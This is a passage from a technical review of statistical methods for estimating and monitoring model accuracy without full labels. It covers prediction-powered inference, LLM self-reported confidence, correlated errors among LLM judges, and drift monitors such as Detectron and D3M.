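With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses the labels alone. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. The variance is lowest at

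λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)),

which the user estimates from the data. For the original grader, λ is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 78.3% with nearly the same standard error as before. For the uninformative grader, λ is almost zero, so the estimate returns to 79% with a standard error of 2.9 points.

In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the estimate from the labels alone, but in small samples it can be, because estimating λ adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that tuning helps only if the correlation between y and f is high enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Right-or-wrong labels are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but the correlation of 0.68 in the example is far above them. The method in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval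 with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) instead adjusts how much it relies on the grader as evidence about the grader's quality accumulates, and returns to human labels alone if the grader is too poor.

A classifier needs no separate grader because its confidence can serve as f. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five networks on ImageNet. The estimates were about as precise as those from 50% more labels alone. Unlike difference of confidences, this method measures the model's overconfidence on the target itself. If a shift makes confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

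### How many labels are enough

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the variance formula to calculate how many labels are needed. If ρ is the correlation between y and f, and there are many more unlabeled inputs than labeled ones, the tuned method reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². For a grader that only passes or fails outputs, ρ can be calculated from the model's accuracy, the share of right outputs that the grader passes, and the share of wrong outputs that it fails. In the example these are 79%, 97% and 62%, and ρ² is 0.46.

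The table applies their exact formula to this grader, with 10,000 unlabeled outputs:

| 95% confidence interval | Labels alone | Labels with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 255 | 140 |
| ± 3 points | 708 | 396 |
| ± 2 points | 1,593 | 924 |
| ± 1 point | 6,373 | 4,334 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels if people label everything. Using the grader saves 45% of the labels in the top row but only 32% in the bottom row, where the 10,000 unlabeled outputs no longer far outnumber the labels.

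Checking that a model meets a minimum standard can take hundreds of labels. Suppose a hospital requires 75% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 79%. The hospital needs about 810 labels, or about 460 with the grader, for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval lies above 75%.

A user has to guess ρ before collecting the labels, and a value measured on source data may be too high for the target. If it is, the interval will be wider than planned but still valid.

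### Choosing which inputs to label

Labels are more informative on inputs where the model's success is hard to predict. Suppose a model is confident on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs and right on 98% of them, and is right on only half of the other 1,000. Its accuracy is 93.2%. Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups like these and takes a random sample from each. The best division of the labels is in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of y within it. This assigns 143 of 200 labels to the confident group and 57 to the uncertain one:

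| How the 200 labels are chosen | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| At random from all inputs | 1.8 |
| 180 confident, 20 uncertain | 1.5 |
| 143 confident, 57 uncertain | 1.2 |

With a simple random sample, the lowest of these standard errors would take about 410 labels.

The model would be right on about 84% of the 200 labeled inputs, because the sample contains too many uncertain ones. Weighting each labeled input by the inverse of its probability of being chosen corrects for this. Each labeled input from the confident group then represents 9,000/143, or about 63, inputs, and each one from the uncertain group represents 1,000/57, or about 17.5. These weights bring the expected estimate back to 93.2%.

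The estimate is unbiased even if the groups are based on a poor guess about where the model fails, but a poor guess makes it somewhat less precise. For example, if a shift has reduced accuracy in the confident group to 60%, the same division of labels gives a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.5 for a simple random sample.

Active testing gives each input its own probability of being labeled, π, and often updates these probabilities as labels arrive. Combined with an automatic guess, the estimate is the average over all inputs of

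f + (c/π)(y − f),

where c is 1 for labeled inputs and 0 for the rest. An input with π = 0.02 is labeled one time in 50 and then counts 50 times, so its expected contribution is correct. The most useful inputs are those on which f is likely to be far from y. As with importance weighting, however, every input needs some chance of being labeled, and very small chances lead to very large weights.

### Sensitivity, AUC and unequal labeling

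Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUC, which are not simple averages over inputs. For sensitivity, it works as follows:

1. Compute sensitivity on the labeled inputs.
2. Compute it again on the same inputs, with predicted labels in place of the true ones.
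3. Compute it with predicted labels on all inputs.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, multiply by a tuned weight, and add this to the result of step 1.

If some inputs were more likely to be labeled than others, steps 1 and 2 weight each input by 1/π. The weight in step 4 matters here too. Zou and colleagues point out that an earlier method for active sampling omits this weight and can be less precise than using the weighted labels alone.

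This version allows labeled and unlabeled inputs to differ, under three assumptions. First, the choice of inputs to label may depend on recorded features but, given those features, must not depend on the label. Second, every kind of input must have some chance of being labeled and some chance of being left unlabeled. Third, the user must know π, the probability that an input is labeled given its features, or estimate it well, for example with a correctly specified statistical model. Someone who designed the sample can guarantee all three. The method can also use labels from one population to estimate performance in another, with weights of (1 − π)/π, but this amounts to importance weighting, so the result again depends on the covariate shift assumption.

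In simulations with five predictors of varying quality, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. Even random noise as the predictor did not make the estimates less precise. Zou and colleagues also tested the method on 4,497 Portuguese wines, estimating how well a wine's density identifies red wines. They labeled wines with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on quality. The table gives standard errors in points, with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

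| Measure | Labels alone | With predicted labels | All wines labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| False positive rate | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The predicted labels therefore roughly halved the standard errors. But they came from a model with an AUC of 0.996, and the labeling probabilities were known exactly, so this was close to a best case.

The predicted labels can also come from the model under test. This helps with sensitivity and AUC but not with squared error, because a model's error against its own predictions is always zero. Accuracy has a similar problem if the model's predicted classes serve as labels, since every prediction would then count as correct, but using the model's confidence instead avoids this.

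### Audit models

Labels can also show where a model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small labeled target sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model is right on a given input. The audit model can use the original features, the original model's confidence, disagreement within an ensemble, and distance from the training data. Judging whether a prediction is right is simpler than classifying the input, so training the audit model takes fewer labels than retraining the original model.

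Zhou and colleagues use the audit model to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the right one for at least 90% of inputs. They use the rest of the labeled sample to determine how large the sets must be. In one test, they trained a tumor classifier on Camelyon17 patches from one hospital and applied it to a mix of 90% patches from that hospital and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 labels. All methods reached 90% coverage overall, but standard prediction sets contained the right class much less often where the classifier was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage there while keeping the sets about as small on average. Retraining the classifier gave overly large sets, which did not distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a good audit model can be hard to train with very few labels.

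An audit model could also supply f, because it is trained to predict the ideal f, the true probability that the model is right on each input. The correction needs labels the audit model has not seen, since its errors on its own training examples are too small. If half of the labels are used for training and half for the correction, the result beats using all the labels directly only if ρ² is above one half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reduces this loss by rotating the two roles, so that every label helps with both training and correction. Its estimates were consistently more precise than those from a single split.

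### Labels from selected cases

In practice, labels often come from cases that someone had a reason to check, so the guarantee for random samples no longer applies. Suppose people review only the outputs that the automatic grader fails, which means they never see the wrong outputs it passes. At the rates in the earlier example, they would find that 13% of the failed outputs are right and conclude that the grader is too strict. Adding 13 points to the grader's 84% would give an accuracy of 97%, whereas the random sample implied about 78%.

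No weighting can fix this, because the passed outputs had no chance of being labeled. The same problem arises if a hospital orders biopsies only for patients a model flags. If the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and 60 of those are ill, its precision is 60%. But its sensitivity would be 100% if none of the other 900 were ill, and 50% if 60 of them were. Biopsies of more flagged patients would not show which is true.

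Weights work when selection depends only on recorded features. For example, Zou and colleagues note that people in high-income areas may be more likely to receive a diagnosis because they can attend appointments more easily. Weights can correct for this if the data include each person's area and people from every area have some chance of a diagnosis. They cannot correct for selection based on unrecorded information, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks ill.

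User complaints are even less representative, because they depend on whether the output was right. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and users report 20 of the 100 wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Only 9 of the 29 reported outputs (31%) are right, although the model's accuracy is 90%. Collecting more complaints would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 90%.

Reserving some labels for a random sample of unselected cases avoids these problems. If 60 of the hospital's 900 unflagged patients were ill, a random sample of 100 unflagged patients would include about seven who were ill.

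## Estimating a language model's accuracy on new tasks

A language model rarely has a clear source distribution, because most of its training data is unpublished and people use it for many tasks that its developers never tested. The aim is to estimate, without reference answers, how often it will answer a new set of prompts correctly. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses four label-free measures to compare collections of user prompts and finds significant shifts over time, between user groups and between places. As with images, such a shift doesn't show whether accuracy has changed.

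Free text also makes it harder to decide what counts as correct. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Automatic matching with the reference answers gave accuracies of 86% and 88%. For example, it treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. After the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, the accuracies rose to 90.9% and 91.9%. Methods that compare a model's answers with each other need the same kind of matching, so they can make the same mistakes.

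### Token probabilities

A language model answering multiple-choice questions works much like a classifier. Its probabilities for the answer options, rescaled to sum to one, can replace the classifier's softmax outputs, so average confidence and ATC apply directly.

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a free-text answer. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.68, their product. A longer answer with the same meaning would usually get a lower probability. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.88, reduces the effect of length. The model may divide its probability among several correct wordings, so neither number is the probability that the answer is true. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares several label-free signals on Llama 3.1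 and Gemma 2. The probability of the whole answer was the best signal for short answers, but all of the signals were close to chance for long ones.

An early method learned from other tasks how to convert such scores into an accuracy estimate. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) summarized each dataset by the percentiles of the model's confidence scores, then trained a small regression model to predict accuracy from them. They used 91 datasets and four models that are now long outdated. The regression beat average confidence, temperature scaling and ATC in 8 of 12 settings, but no method was reliable in every setting. On average, the regression's estimates were about as accurate as those from testing the model on 40 labeled examples.

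### Stated confidence

One can also ask a model how confident it is. Meyer and colleagues had each model state a probability along with its answer, then asked it in a separate call how likely the answer was to be correct. They also drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first. The table shows the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones and the calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

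| Signal | DeepSeek: AUC | DeepSeek: calibration error | Sonnet: AUC | Sonnet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 2.9 | 0.937 | 4.8 |
| Confidence asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 13.3 | 0.959 | 7.5 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 6.4 | 0.790 | 14.4 |

As with classifiers, the average of the confidence scores estimates accuracy on the whole set. This estimate is off by at most the calibration error, and by less if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good estimate. When asked for its confidence afterwards, DeepSeek gave scores that separated right answers from wrong ones well, but they averaged 77.6%, so the accuracy estimate would be 13 points too low.

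A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 points per answer. Their results are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors.

### Agreement between two samples

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Self-consistency is the share of further answers that agree with a given one. Estimating it for each question takes many samples, but Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, show that two are enough for calibration:

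1. Generate two independent answers to each of several hundred unlabeled questions, and record whether they agree.
2. Give the first answer a score, such as its token probability or the output of a small model trained to predict agreement.
3. Fit a rising step function that maps each score to the share of answer pairs that agree at about that score.
4. For a new question, generate one answer and use the step function to turn its score into a confidence.

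One pair gives only a yes or a no, but the average over many pairs with similar scores reveals how consistent such answers are.

The step function preserves the average, so the average confidence on the questions used for fitting equals the share of pairs that agree. The method's accuracy estimate for a whole dataset is therefore the agreement rate of two samples. This is the generalization disagreement equality (GDE) again, with two answers from one model in place of two training runs. It relies on the same kind of calibration, applied to the share of a model's samples that give each answer.

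Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on math problems and short factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They also fitted the method on one language or dataset and applied it to another. The last column averages over different tasks from the other two columns, so values should only be compared within a column.

| Method | AUC | Calibration error | Calibration error under shift |
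|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.655 | 19.7 | 17.5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| Two samples, applied to token probability | 0.647 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Two samples, with a learned score | 0.685 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Self-consistency from 100 samples | 0.836 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Correctness labels, with a learned score | 0.732 | 5.1 | – |

Token probabilities were consistently too high, so most of their calibration error would carry over to an accuracy estimate. The two-sample method removed much of this error, but under shift its advantage depended on which score it used. When fitted on one math dataset and applied to another, the version based on token probability had a calibration error of 14.0 points, compared with 10.1 for the unadjusted probabilities.

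Stated confidence did far worse here than in the trivia test. The models were smaller and the tasks often harder, which may explain much of the difference. A signal that works for one model may not work for another.

Consistency can also help compare models without estimating their accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) divides the number of consistent answers by the number of inconsistent ones. For GPT-4o mini, this ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy across datasets. However, the model with the highest ratio was the most accurate in only 60% of cases.

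### Confidence compared with a few labels

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, a study of how models forget old skills during training, also compared two ways to estimate accuracy on a task. One was the model's average confidence, and the other was its accuracy on a few labeled questions. The table gives the average errors in percentage points:

| Model | Average confidence | 4 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
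|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

For the two older models, four labeled examples gave a better estimate of accuracy than average confidence did. For Qwen3.5-4B, average confidence was slightly better than 16 labeled examples but worse than 64. Without labels, a user could not know which case applied.

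Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B, but its confidence had a lower rank correlation with accuracy across tasks (0.61 compared with 0.68). With only seven tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. All three models are small, so these results don't show how well confidence would predict accuracy for the largest current models. By contrast, the error from estimating accuracy with 64 random labels averages at most about 5 points for any model.

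### When consistent answers are wrong

Every estimate based on consistency assumes that repeated answers are probably right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this assumption with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They scored consistency from 0 to 1.

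Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants. Raising the threshold or drawing more samples would not expose such errors.

Consistency is still informative, since consistent answers were right 94% of the time and inconsistent ones 66%. Most wrong answers were consistent largely because 90% of all answers were.

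As the table shows, an estimator that counted every consistent answer as right and every other answer as wrong would even have been accurate here. The table also gives the corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. These figures are rounded and come from an audit in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), where an answer is "consistent" if at least 80% of 50 samples gave it.

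| | Financial questions | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 84.5% | 40% |
| Consistent and wrong | 5.2% | 37% |
| Inconsistent and right | 6.8% | 8% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.5% | 15% |
| True accuracy | 91.3% | 48% |
| Estimated accuracy | 89.7% | 77% |

Like ATC, the estimate works when consistent errors and inconsistent right answers are about equally common. On the financial questions, the two are nearly equal. On GPQA, consistent errors are more than four times as common as inconsistent right answers, and the estimate is 29 points too high. Averaging the consistency scores would be even less accurate, because GPT-4.1's average score on GPQA was 89%.

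The balance can also change between similar tasks. The models' accuracy was 92% on the easier financial exam and 91% on questions that required calculations from tables, but 48% of errors on the exam were consistent, compared with 83% on the table questions.

Ding's full audit covers 265,000 samples that 53 people drew from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and competition math problems. The rank correlation between consistency and correctness was positive in all 12 comparisons but never above 0.6. The largest model was the most consistent on GPQA but no more accurate than the middle one. The GPT-4.1 models are now old, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the most capable one.

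Consistency may have done so badly on GPQA partly because some of it came from a preference for options in certain positions, regardless of the question. A lack of reasoning may also have contributed, since the middle model's consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 39% when it didn't. The models Zollo and colleagues tested all reasoned before answering, and their self-consistency followed accuracy more closely. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would give high confidence to repeated errors.

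Asking a model the same question in another language is a stricter test than sampling another answer in the same language. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), 11,401 pairs of answers matched across two languages, and only 225 of those pairs (2%) were wrong. However, the study covered only two language pairs and only questions that had passed a series of validity checks. Comparing final answers also can't detect the 225 errors, since the answers in each pair match.

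### Do different models make different mistakes?

Comparing different models should help if they make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, one could calculate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree. On the financial questions, however, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, compared with the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if errors were independent.

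Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this on a larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size.

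Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. A similarity of 0 therefore means they agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable ability from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

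Mistakes in the reference answers could explain some of the errors that accurate models appear to share. When the answer key is wrong, accurate models tend to give the same correct answer, which is then counted as a shared error. In the trivia test, DeepSeek had 14 apparent errors, but only 9 remained after the manual check. Mistakes in the key could account for a larger share of apparent errors as models become more accurate.

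Models also share errors on questions that aren't multiple-choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Asking a different model therefore adds more information than asking the same model again, but much less than an answer with independent errors would.

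### Turning a judge's verdicts into an accuracy

A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. The share of answers it accepts is an obvious accuracy estimate, but usually a biased one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, express the bias in terms of the judge's sensitivity s, the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity r, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is p, the judge accepts a share

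sp + (1 − r)(1 − p).

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.7, a model that is 50% accurate appears to be 60% accurate, and one that is 90% accurate appears to be 84% accurate. Solving for p gives the correction

p = (share accepted + r − 1) / (s + r − 1).

This is the confusion-matrix method for label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. Measuring s and r requires human labels, but the labeled answers may come from a task on which the model has a different accuracy, as long as s and r are the same on both tasks. That is a strong assumption for a new task. If wrong answers there are more convincing and r falls to 0.5, a model that is 50% accurate has 70% of its answers accepted, and the corrected estimate is 67%.

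The tested model and the judge can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues had a judge answer each question and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15 of 100 questions and a weaker model is wrong on 30, including 12 that the judge also gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 7 of those 12, they agree on 74 questions, including the 67 that both get right, so the weaker model appears to be 74% accurate instead of 70%. But a model that was right on 95 questions would appear much less accurate than it is, because the judge would reject its right answers to the questions the judge got wrong. In the experiment, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, and underestimated that of stronger ones.

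Goel and colleagues found a related bias when language models judged free-text answers without a reference answer. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

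### How much a panel of judges adds

If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to judges that chose the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, gave ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

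More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All rows use the same 400 pairs of responses, so the correlation for the ten judges differs slightly from the main result. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent judgments, but a majority vote of the 11 judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest alone. Wrong reference labels may again explain some of the correlation among the best judges.

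Even when models all agree, they can be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They all gave the same answer for 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of these. If nine models this accurate erred independently, their unanimous answers would almost always be right. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have. However, the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

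Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven open models. On the part of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts alone, assuming that the verdicts are independent once the true label is known. It underestimated the judge's total error in all 42 settings. Adding a parameter for the correlation between verdicts helped considerably. On the balanced data, the corrected model's 95% intervals contained the true share of right answers 90% of the time. The corrected model needs at least five verdicts per item and a judge that accepts right answers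 more often than wrong ones. It works poorly if the two acceptance rates are close.

Methods such as prediction-powered inference combine a judge's ratings with some human labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that these methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more capable than the tested model.

### Longer answers and agents

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so one score for the whole answer may mean little. Meyer and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek attach a confidence to each of 100 claims in short biographies. They could check 88 of the claims against Wikipedia articles, which supported 83 and contradicted 5. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The average confidence across all 88 would give an estimated accuracy of 91%, close to the true 94%, although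 the confidence for the false claims was far too high.

Agents are harder to assess because they take many steps to complete a task, and accurate confidence estimates for each step don't determine the success rate for whole tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the agent completes 67% of tasks. If the errors all fall on the same 2% of tasks, it completes 98%. If no task has more than one error, it completes 60%. Comparing repeated runs is also harder than comparing short answers, since two working programs can differ in every line. Zollo and colleagues suggest that agents could use their confidence estimates to decide when to act or ask for help, but they tested only single questions.

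## Monitoring deployed models without labels

A single accuracy estimate can help a hospital decide whether to start using a model, but to decide whether to keep using it, the hospital needs a new estimate for each batch of patients, from PAPE or another suitable estimator, and a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule usually allows some fall in accuracy, because inputs keep changing and many changes do little harm.

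Labels often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. The labels arrive after 37 days, so accuracy measured from them is always at least that far out of date. An estimate made without labels can be used in the meantime, and its error can be measured once the labels arrive.

### How batch size limits detection

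Suppose a model was 90% accurate before deployment and a hospital checks it once a week. To isolate the effect of batch size, suppose also that the hospital gets every label immediately. It raises an alarm if the week's accuracy is so low that chance would explain it at most 5% of the time. If accuracy falls to p, a batch of n inputs reveals the fall 80% of the time when the fall is at least

1.64 × √(0.9 × 0.1/n) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

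The last column of the table is for a hospital that tolerates a 5-point fall in accuracy and so needs evidence that accuracy is below 85%.

| Inputs per batch | Smallest detectable fall (points) | With 5 points tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.9 | 18.7 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 6.3 |

With a batch of 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital would miss a 7-point fall in accuracy almost half the time. Without labels, the shift can also bias the estimator. If it makes the estimator 3 points more optimistic, it hides a 3-point fall, and a larger batch doesn't help.

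### Detectron: critics trained on a small batch

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a monitor called Detectron for batches as small as ten inputs. Like the critic bound, it trains critics to disagree with the deployed model, but it produces an alarm instead of a bound on error:

1. Train a critic to classify the labeled training data correctly and to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch.
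2. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees, and train another critic on the rest. Stop after five critics.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any critic disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 random batches of held-out source data of the same size.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than in 95% of the source batches.

Step 4 needs no target data, so the user can finish it before deployment. In step 1, each input in a batch of 20 has a weight of 1/21. Disagreeing on the whole batch therefore counts slightly less than classifying one more training example correctly, which discourages critics from giving up accuracy on the source. Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained the critics on, because splitting such a small batch would leave too few for either purpose. Critics can also learn to disagree on some source inputs, so disagreement on a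 target batch is meaningful only when compared with disagreement on source batches.

A second version averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the critics, and compares how uncertain these averages are on new and source inputs. The table shows the percentage of batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs on which each version and D3M, a later method, raised an alarm. The heart-disease records come from different hospitals.

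| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 24, 57, 82 | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45, 88, 100 | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 |
| D3M | 38, 25, 69 | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |

On Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift from ten unlabeled patches 97% of the time. Koh and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3%, which an alarm triggered by three or more errors in ten labeled patches would detect only 61% of the time. Detectron must therefore be responding to the change in the images, such as their stains, and not only to the model's errors. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that sufficiently strong disagreement implies that the inputs have changed, but not that accuracy has fallen, so a harmless change could also trigger Detectron.

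Marchant and colleagues found a weakness in Detectron's training loss when there are more than two classes. The loss rewards a critic for spreading its probability evenly over every class except the deployed model's. With five classes, each of the other four gets a quarter of that probability, so the critic changes its prediction only where the incentive to disagree is more than four times the incentive to agree. In their heart-disease test, the corrected loss raised the AUC by 0.09 with batches of ten patients, 0.07 with 20 and less than 0.01 with 50.

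### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron trains new critics for every batch, which is slow, and it needs the training data, which may be unavailable if the records are confidential. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which avoids both problems. D3M trains the network with a last layer that outputs a distribution over logits instead of one fixed set. For each batch, it samples many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on source batches. Once the model is deployed, D3M needs only ordinary predictions and random draws.

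The table makes D3M look closer to Detectron than it is. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, but the Detectron results they compare it with match the ones Ginsberg and colleagues got at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the uncertainty version of Detectron, which did better on heart disease. D3M's results on heart disease varied greatly between training runs. With 20 patients, its detection rate averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so a hospital that trained one monitor might get one that almost never raises an alarm.

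D3M's results are more encouraging on hospital records, where the model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later six-month periods, its performance barely changed and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. Nguyen and colleagues let the user choose the batch size, since small batches give earlier but noisier alarms, and staff may start to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

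### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

If each weekly check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 independent checks is 93%. Dividing the 5% equally among the checks leaves about 0.1% for each, but with 1,000 labeled inputs a week this raises the smallest detectable fall in accuracy from 2.4 to 3.9 points. It also requires the user to fix the number of checks in advance.

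Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences instead. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a bound after every input, and with 95% probability all the bounds hold at once, so the user can look as often as they like. The alarm rule has three steps:

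1. Compute an upper bound on the model's error from labeled source data.
2. As labels arrive from the target, keep updating a lower bound on the average error since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerated rise in error.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. For example, suppose the source error is 10%, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the tolerated rise is 5 points. The alarm then sounds once the lower bound on target error passes 17.5%. The method works for any kind of shift, including gradual ones and changes in the labeling rule, because it uses true labels.

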